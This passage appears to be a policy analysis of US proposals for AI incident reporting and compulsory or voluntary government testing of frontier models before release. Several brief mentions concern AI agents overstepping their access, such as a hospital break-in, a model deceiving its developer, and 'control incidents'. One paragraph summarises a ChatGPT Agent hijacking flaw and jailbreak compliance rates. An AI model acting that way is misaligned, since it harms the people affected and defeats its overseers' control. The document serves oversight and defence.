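Blackburn's draft would let developers and their employees report incidents to Homeland Security anonymously. Anonymity protects the person reporting better than confidentiality does, because the agency never learns a name it could leak. But officials may be unable to ask follow-up questions, and false reports are harder to weed out. A proposed Defense Department program would instead create a process for protected disclosures by service members, civilian employees and contractors at any tier, according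 to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*.

Reports may also become public through the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts the assessment reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under its rules for independent verification. It has no similar exemption for incident reports, internal-use summaries or the unredacted versions of public documents. This is odd, because developers must publish redacted versions of the IVOs' reports anyway, while incident reports are supposed to stay confidential.

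The government could still withhold much of this material under the general exemption for confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A summary of a company's test methods would probably qualify. An agent's break-in at a hospital is harder to describe as commercial information, though the exemptions for classified information and law enforcement records might cover parts of a report on it.

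The need-to-know rule would probably not prevent the reports from being released under the Freedom of Information Act. A statute passed since 2009 can block disclosure under that act only if it cites the relevant exemption, and this rule does not. A copy held by a state attorney general would also fall under that state's own records law unless federal law said otherwise. The 2022 cyber-incident law exempts its reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws, and Congress could copy that clause into the FRONTIER Act.

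### Comparing the agencies

The agency that receives the reports needs technical skill, the ability to keep secrets, independence from efforts to promote the industry, and the power to act on what it learns, but no candidate has all four.

Understanding an incident report takes knowledge of both computer intrusions and how models behave. CISA has expertise in intrusions but seems to need more AI specialists. Representative Vince Fong's BRIDGE AI Act would start a pilot program to bring them in, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. CAISI evaluates models, so it knows more about their behavior than about intrusions. The Under Secretary's office would start with neither kind of expertise unless the department transferred CAISI's staff to it. The Defense Department, through the NSA, probably has the best combination of the two.

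The Defense Department also has the most experience with classified information, but each of these departments has lost sensitive material. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the Commerce Secretary's email, and a member of the Air National Guard leaked classified Pentagon documents online. In 2024, intruders broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. Reports on how developers protect their weights would attract the same kinds of thieves. Whichever agency receives the reports should keep the most sensitive ones off ordinary office networks and delete details it no longer needs.

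The strongest objection to sending the reports to the Commerce Department is that it may not be independent, because its mission is to promote American business. Its recent record on chip exports has added to the concern. Licensing records released in November showed that it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, Lau and colleagues reported. The investigation has proved nothing so far, and approving chip sales is different from reading safety reports, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would appoint the official who reads them.

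The Defense Department has a different conflict of interest. It is a major customer that wants powerful models quickly, and it could be reluctant to publicize faults in a system its forces use. Homeland Security has a smaller stake in the industry's growth, which is the best argument for Blackburn's choice.

The Commerce Department would have the most power to act under the FRONTIER Act, because its Secretary could order a developer to suspend a dangerous model. The Under Secretary would advise on such an order but could not issue or veto one. CISA's binding directives do not apply to private developers. The Pentagon can refuse or end a contract, which is a serious threat, but only to its suppliers.

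The Commerce Department is still a reasonable choice for the industry as a whole, because it already has CAISI's expertise and the bill would also give it the power to act. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring Senate confirmation and a fixed term for the Under Secretary, and by having an inspector general check each year whether staff reviewed reports on time. Without such changes, Homeland Security would be the safer recipient, even though it would need to hire more specialists.

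### Why pilots report to NASA

In aviation, some confidential reports go to an agency other than the regulator. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 to spread such warnings. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA arranged for NASA to run the program from 1976. NASA understood aviation but had no power over pilots. Its analysts read each report, call the author if they need more detail, and remove identifying information before adding the report to a public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics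 and others now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year.

The reasoning applies fairly well to engineers at AI companies. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent too much access is in much the same position as a pilot who misread a chart. Both know something useful but could lose their jobs by admitting the mistake. An outside body with technical skill and no power to punish could collect such accounts, remove the names and warn every developer about the weakness. CAISI, which today cannot compel anyone, is the closest equivalent to NASA. But the comparison would weaken if CAISI served a Secretary who could shut down a model.

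Confidential reporting works less well for companies than for pilots. NASA can conceal one pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands, but a report about an unreleased model might match only one developer. Officials also need to know which company has lost its model weights in order to help it, whereas the FAA can correct a confusing chart without knowing who misread it. Even in aviation, operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of the worst events, rather than relying on confidential reports. The board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate.

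Representative Morgan Luttrell's ROOT CAUSE Act would create a similar investigative body, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, inside CISA. It would look for the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no regulatory power, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. It could learn from an incident after the emergency, but companies would still need somewhere to report the incident on the first day.

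An AI law could use two reporting channels, as aviation does. Companies would have to report serious incidents to an agency that can act on them. Engineers could report minor errors and near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone. The FRONTIER Act instead sends both kinds of report to the Under Secretary, with copies to any state prosecutor who has opted in.

### One recipient or several

The main argument for a single recipient is speed. Suppose Birch has a $150 million Pentagon contract and discovers at noon on Monday that someone has copied its weights. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and S. 5601, Birch would owe separate reports to the Commerce and Defense departments by noon on Thursday. If the theft posed an imminent risk to life, it would also have to tell law enforcement by noon on Tuesday. Each report would have its own legal test and form, and the staff who could complete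 them would also be needed to stop the theft.

Routine filings would overlap too. Each year Birch would send the Commerce Department four internal-use summaries and a register renewal, and would recertify its security to the Pentagon at least four times. A single office would reduce this work and could notice patterns that agencies with only part of the record would miss. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make a similar argument about state laws. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard."

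Anthropic's draft would concentrate authority further. Companies would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department itself would have to ask a federal judge to halt one. Companies would avoid conflicting orders, but a model that worried the Pentagon could stay in use if the Commerce Department disagreed.

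If only one agency receives the reports, it can also fail to act without anyone noticing. Its officials might miss a report, lack the clearances to understand it or prefer not to embarrass an important company. A second agency with a copy can ask why nothing has happened. The Pentagon also has reason to want direct notice, since it may need to disconnect a compromised model from a weapons program within hours.

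A single filing with automatic copies would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements. A company would complete one form, and the system would send it to the Commerce Department, CISA and the NSA, and also to the Pentagon if the company was one of its suppliers. The 2022 cyber-incident law similarly requires federal agencies that receive cyber-incident reports to share them with CISA within 24 hours. It also lets a company avoid filing twice if it has already given substantially the same information to another agency that has an agreement with CISA.

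Companies may need legal protection before they accept wider sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields businesses from liability when they voluntarily share cyber threat information with the government, but it expires on December 11, 2026. The defense bill passed by the House would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The law deals with cyber threats and defenses, so even if Congress extends it, it might not protect a company that reported a model deceiving its developer.

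## Voluntary testing by the NSA and the Commerce Department

The government currently tests frontier models only when their developers agree. Executive Order 14409 covers hacking ability, while CAISI's separate agreements with individual companies also cover other dangers, such as chemical weapons.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three cabinet members 60 days to design the system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary acting through the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing models.

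A model would go through the system in four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, or standardized test, of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
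4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

In the first step, the NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, the determination sets the threshold, and the order is unclear about who applies it to each model. But whoever sets the threshold largely decides which models count as covered.

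The 30-day period of government access ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. Some news accounts confuse the two releases. Suppose the invented company Birch plans to give a model to power companies on March 31 and to the public on May 15. Under the order, government access could begin on March 1. If the period ran up to the public release, access might not begin until April 15, two weeks after the power companies got the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so Birch could offer five days and still follow the order.

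Under the order, officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," but they do not have to publish anything or recommend whether a model is safe to release. Section 3 states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," but this limit applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves the agencies' existing powers, and later in June the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

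Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials mishandled a company's model, the company would have to sue under another law.

### Why 90 days became 30

The order followed Anthropic's April preview of Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected. He said he postponed it because he "didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

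The earlier draft had a 90-day review. The law-firm analysis *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* on Mondaq describes the change to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware described the draft's review as mandatory for companies, while IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, described it as voluntary. They may have been describing different drafts, since the administration changed course several times that spring.

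David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes his reasoning that a 30-day review can run alongside a company's other launch preparations. But if officials find a serious problem on the 28th day, the company must either delay the release or go ahead without a proper fix.

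Sacks also wrote that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not to incremental versions of existing models. The order has no such limit. If four updates each raised a model's score on a hacking test by 15 percent, each might look incremental, but the last version would score about 75 percent higher than the original.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House had still not released it by September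 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the August meetings or were briefed on them, and who spoke to reporters. The table compares the order with their descriptions of the framework in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
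| Models covered | Any model above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open models | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Version to test | Developers may ask about models still under development | Officials encouraged companies to share versions close to public release |
| Who runs the review | Several agencies, with the NSA's director determining the threshold | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
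| Publication | Benchmark classified; no requirement to publish the framework | The White House does not plan to publish it |

During a review, the framework would limit which employees could use a model. The model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. These precautions are sensible because a tested model might be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

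The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on security grounds. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can restrict access, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more useful for open models than for closed ones. Supporters of open models argue that releasing weights improves security because more people can study a model and build defenses with it. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on such models. But the government could offer voluntary tests without limiting what developers later publish.

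Asking for near-final versions also has a drawback, because developers can fix a problem more easily if they learn of it early. But a test of an early version may reveal little about the model that customers will use, since later training can add abilities and safeguards. The framework could ask for a short check midway through development and a full test before release.

Critics have focused on the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said the country cannot rely on "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether officials had national security reasons or simply did not want outside comment. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Other companies would have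 to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, unless the White House briefed them too.

### Which models the government has reviewed

The government reviewed several models before the framework was ready. In June it worked with Anthropic to improve the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two models under export controls, before customers regained access. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Semafor reported that officials expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, so these reviews are probably a fair guide to how the framework works.

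Forlini describes all of these reviews but gives no scores or findings from any of them. Neither she nor Axios names a company that has formally joined the framework. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found serious flaws, found nothing, or had too little time to look properly.

### CAISI's agreements and capacity

CAISI's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. CAISI planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements and to work closely with its British counterpart. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In a release quoted by longform.social, CAISI promised "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research."

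The center used to publish some of its results. In late 2024, it and the British institute released reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. A business could use such figures to choose a model.

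By August 2026 CAISI had stopped releasing such reports, and members of Congress were asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reported that the administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more money and influence.

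The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the five companies each submitted three major models a year, CAISI would have 15 to test. At 30 days each, the reviews would take 450 days in total, so they would often overlap. Even if the center spent its whole budget on these tests, it would have only about $670,000 per model. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized ten times its current budget.

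CAISI has continued to publish guidance and tests. By mid-October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." On November 24 the center asked for comments on NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it.

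In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, developed with CAISI, whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. High accuracy does not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon, since that also takes materials and laboratory skill.

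Scale kept DualChem's questions private so that developers could not train models to answer them, but it published overall results. The NSA could similarly keep its hacking tasks classified while reporting whether a model passed the threshold and whether the developer fixed the problems testers found. Some scores might help an adversary choose a model to steal, but that does not justify withholding every result.

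### Testing danger and preventing theft

The NSA has two AI tasks that are easy to confuse. Under the June order, its director helps decide how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are. The agency's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, works on protecting AI systems from spies and saboteurs. A model's ability to hack doesn't determine how well it is protected from theft.

National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, dated June 5, gave the center more of this protective work. It directs the NSA, through the center, and other national security agencies to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include sharing information, providing technical support and conducting joint tests. These tests would check, for instance, whether an intruder could steal a model's weights, and would not necessarily measure what the model can do.

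The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, the bill from Senators Young and Kelly, is also meant to protect AI systems from theft. A House version, introduced in June 2025, calls the guidance an "AI Security Playbook." The NSA would identify weak points at data centers and AI companies, determine which components would help an adversary most, and recommend ways to detect and stop theft. The playbook could help developers guard their model weights, but it would not show whether a model could help build a weapon.

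The two tasks overlap in one place. The House version concerns AI whose theft would gravely threaten national security, and the NSA cannot identify such systems without knowing something about what they can do. It could learn this from CAISI or from a developer's own tests, so the bill does not need to give the agency a testing program.

CAISI, CISA and an NSA center issued the October guidance on control incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls the NSA center the "Super Intelligence Security Center," apparently a new name for the same center. The guidance recommends that developers shut down unwanted behavior and confirm that they have contained it before agents resume work. The recommendations draw partly on CAISI's experience testing frontier models, which is one practical benefit of letting the NSA and CAISI work together.

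Congress could use the annual defense bill to give either body new duties or money, but the three AI measures that leaders had cleared for the bill by early December concern only chips.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The public description of the Super Intelligence Force gives it no testing role. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will also review how agencies learn of breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account of the group's charter. That account describes no power to demand a model or overrule the NSA's threshold.

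The Super Intelligence Force could still influence testing through its members. Besides Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (Townhall, 2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped design the June framework. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, although the Defense Secretary directs the NSA's daily work. The personnel office could help hire testers.

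Clayton has emphasized winning the race with other countries. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. He argues that leading the field will better equip the United States to deal with the dangers. But a group with this priority may be reluctant to support tests that delay an American model.

### What developers gain and what they can withhold

Government testers can find flaws that a company has missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The company has since urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests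 it finds the work useful.

The NSA can offer testing that private testers cannot, because it knows which techniques foreign hackers use and which American systems they target. A developer may also gain some influence over which power companies or banks get its model early. The order gives no criteria for choosing these partners, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

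In return, participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on how the government uses a model. The limits matter because the NSA also spies on foreign governments and might find a powerful hacking model useful in its own operations. The framework is secret, so outsiders do not know what limits it sets.

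A developer can still decline to ask whether a model meets the threshold, submit the model for only a few days, or refuse to share its own test results. It could also provide a version with safeguards that block hacking requests, and then a low score might reflect the safeguards more than the model's ability. Testers need a version without those safeguards to measure what someone could do with stolen weights, and a version with them to see how well the safeguards work.

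The greatest limitation is that the order ties government access to a planned release, so the government might never test a model that a developer plans to use only internally. Even a developer that followed the order fully might run a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack before the government saw the model.

### Whether participation is really voluntary

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but noted how much administrative structure it creates. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the secret benchmark to bring developers into contact with the government.

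The government's conduct in June put more pressure on companies than the text of the order does. After the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the result a system of "soft compliance." *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports her view that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk.

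Officials could also use the system to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization." Before the Mythos preview, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. A developer in a similar dispute might reasonably doubt that its model would get a fair review.

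The program is most plausibly voluntary for smaller developers. The order contains no penalty for staying out, and Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to testing in 2024, before the June measures, so pressure does not explain all of their cooperation. But both companies now know that officials may restrict a model whether or not its developer volunteers it, which makes refusing a review a serious business risk.

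Officials can get access to a model by pressuring a company, but this does not oblige the company to reveal an embarrassing test result or mention a model it uses only internally. Companies also lack the protections that a compulsory system would normally provide, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint before the August meeting. They asked the White House what standards it used to judge models, objected to its shifting case-by-case instructions, and called for public rules in a federal statute.

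## Compulsory government testing before release

Two bills before Congress and a proposal from OpenAI would require developers to submit their most capable models for government testing before release. Each names a different tester, and they differ on whether a bad result should stop a release.

| | American AI Security Act (bill) | S. 2938 (bill) | OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
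| Tester | NSA | Energy Department | CAISI |
| Time limit for the test | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension | None | Congress would set one |
| What can hold up a release | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations | Failure to take part or to hand over material | An unfinished evaluation |
| If the government is late | The developer may release the model | Unclear | The developer may release the model |

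### A forerunner in 2024

On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. It would have covered models available to people in the United States and trained with more than 10^26 operations, including specialized models for fields such as biology and hacking.

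The office would have designed a standard test to compare a model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks with a baseline of what a person could do without the model. Each developer would have run the test on its own model and sent the office the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days, and it could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks.

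A rejected developer had a right to an explanation and could request a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each with a 90-day limit. A developer that failed the first review, spent a month fixing its model and passed the second could have waited about seven months. Having developers run the test would have saved the government work, but companies would have been testing themselves with a release at stake. Under the current proposals, the government runs the test.

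### The American AI Security Act

Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer would do so before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, according to MeriTalk. The local station New Jersey 101.5 describes the access as "full" in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Neither account specifies whether the NSA would hold a copy of the weights or test the model on the developer's machines. A copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, while testing on the developer's machines might let the company see which secret techniques the NSA was trying.

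The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, so in practice they would be closer to orders. MeriTalk mentions no right of appeal. If the NSA told Birch to remove its model's ability to analyze malicious software, hospitals that used the model to defend their networks would lose a useful tool, and Birch would need a way to argue for a narrower fix. Congress could copy the appeal process from S. 5616.

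If the government misses its 30-day deadline, the developer may release the model, so officials cannot block it by never finishing the review. But if the 30 days begin when a company first submits a model, the company could send incomplete records and let the time run out. S. 5616 avoided this by starting its 90 days when the office accepted the developer's notice, but that would have let officials delay a release by withholding acceptance. A fair rule would give the NSA a few days to reject an incomplete submission and would start the period automatically if the agency did not reject it.

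Gottheimer's main argument for compulsory testing is that companies may not keep cooperating voluntarily. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he praised companies for working with the government after Anthropic's Mythos announcement, but added that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm." In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he said the government should decide whether to approve a model or tell its developer to "make these changes."

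Compulsory testing would cover American companies that preferred not to cooperate, but it would do little about foreign developers that publish their weights abroad. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, MeriTalk reported, but the public could still download them. Opponents can reasonably object that American companies would wait up to two months while Chinese competitors would not. But the review would also protect the American lead in one respect, because a company that learns of a dangerous flaw before release can avoid a disaster that might bring much harsher rules.

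### One model's path through an NSA review

Suppose Congress has passed the bill, the Commerce Department has written the rules, and Birch wants to release a new model in the summer of 2028. Suppose also that the 30 days begin when Birch submits the model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1, 2028 | Birch gives the NSA access to the model and its records |
| May 22 | Testers find that the model can take over a control system used in many water plants |
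| May 31 | The first 30 days end, and the NSA extends the review |
| June 26 | The NSA recommends that Birch block such attacks and warn the control system's manufacturer |
| June 30 | Last day for the NSA to finish |
| July 17 | Birch completes the changes and releases the model |
| September 1 | Birch submits a version that customers can fine-tune, and a new review begins |
| October 31 | Last day for the NSA to finish the new review |

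Birch waits 77 days from submission to release and spends 21 of them on its own repairs. If the testers had found nothing and finished by May 31, Birch could have released the model that day.

The missed-deadline rule produces a worse result. If the NSA had still been writing its report on June 30, Birch could have released the model unchanged on July 1, even though testers had known about the danger to water plants since May 22. Officials might have been able to use another emergency power, but the bill could avoid the problem more simply by letting the NSA issue binding recommendations as it finds each flaw.

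Someone also needs to check the repairs, because a filter that Birch installs in July might stop only half of the attacks. MeriTalk describes no time for a second test. The NSA could finish its main report by day 45 and use the rest of the extension for retesting, but that would leave less time to look for problems.

The September review depends on what the Commerce Department counts as a substantial modification. The FRONTIER Act gives customer fine-tuning as an example, and this bill's rules could do the same. If they did, and Birch made a comparable change every four months, it would have a model under NSA review for up to half of each year.

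Birch might also want to give the model to water companies before releasing it to the public, so that they can find and repair weak systems. If the rules counted this as the initial release, the review would delay the water companies too. An exception for a small group of approved defenders would reduce that delay, but it would allow Birch to share the model before the NSA had finished reviewing it.

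### S. 2938 and the Energy Department

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill before the U.S. Senate would give the Energy Department 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its design and training. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

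That figure is a minimum, and the bill sets no maximum. Birch earns about $5.5 million a day on average, so the minimum fine would take less than a fifth of its daily revenue. Alder, the invented research company with almost no customers, would owe as much in 20 days as it earned in three years.

The program's red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. They would use jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) at least as strong as those expected in real use. Where feasible, the program would also arrange blind evaluations and independent assessments by cleared outsiders. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks testers found and on safety measures.

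The bill bans deployment only when a developer refuses to cooperate with testing, and it does not require the model to pass. A developer could hand over everything the department asked for, receive a report that its model gives useful help with nerve agents, and release the model the next day without breaking this law.

The bill also leaves unclear what a developer must do to "participate in the program." If signing up is enough, a company could release a model before anyone had tested it. If the department must finish testing first, it could hold up a model indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline. Congress should specify which it means.

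These gaps make more sense given that the program is mainly meant to collect evidence for Congress. The Energy Department would use the results to recommend permanent rules, possibly including licenses. It would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), including what the bill calls "potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

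Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). That is a fair description of the bill's control over releases but a less accurate one of its demands for information, because the bill would let the government demand a company's model weights and training data but sets no rules for protecting them.

### OpenAI's blueprint for CAISI

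OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, released on June 2, 2026, proposed that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains after deployment. On June 18, the Institute for Security and Technology released a copy of the blueprint with comments by Fatima Faisal Khan on each provision.

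CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted clear thresholds for when a later version would need a new evaluation, so that developers could release small updates quickly.

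Khan argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice. A developer that disagreed with CAISI could still release the model, and would face only public criticism and perhaps a lawsuit if the model later caused severe harm. She considers that workable for most of the framework but weak for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor liability can undo one. She also objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. The NSA bill provides an extension, but the developer gets automatic permission when it expires.

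OpenAI has an interest in a tester that cannot block its models. But its proposal has an advantage over the NSA bill, because customers and independent researchers could read the government's findings. A company would struggle to justify releasing a model against published advice. The threat of publication would matter less to a developer with few customers or one racing a competitor.

Anthropic proposed a different plan eight days after OpenAI. Khan describes it as similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. The two companies, both of which would be tested, therefore disagree about how much power the government should have.

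### The number of reviews

The yearly workload depends on the number of developers and how often each one submits something:

reviews per year = developers × (new models + substantial modifications)

Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. The government publishes no count of their releases, so the table shows three assumed release rates. The average number of reviews under way at once is the yearly total multiplied by the length of a review in days, divided by 365.

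| Submissions per developer each year | Reviews per year | Under way at once, at 30 days each | Under way at once, at 60 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 new models, 1 modification | 15 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 new models, 3 modifications | 30 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 new models, 8 modifications | 60 | 4.9 | 9.9 |

The lowest rate is probably too low for the largest companies. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to customers by June.

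If each review occupied 15 specialists full time, 60-day reviews would require about 75 people at the middle rate and about 150 at the highest. The government would need more at busy times, because developers often release models in response to one another. Even in a year with only 15 submissions, five could arrive in the same month and have to be reviewed at once. The NSA bill lets a developer proceed when the agency is late, so a shortage of testers could allow models to be released before their reviews are finished.

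Finding experts to run the tests may be harder than paying for the computing. Khan notes that running a finished model costs much less than training one, whereas experts are scarce and industry pays them more than the government does. They would also need security clearances, which can take months to obtain.

The definition of a substantial modification could change the workload more than anything else. If the rules counted every new feature, and each of the five companies added one a month, that alone would require 60 reviews a year. If the rules counted only large jumps in ability, a developer could make a large improvement through a series of small ones without a review. To prevent this, the rules could compare each version with the last one the government tested, rather than with the previous release.

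### Whether the NSA should be the tester

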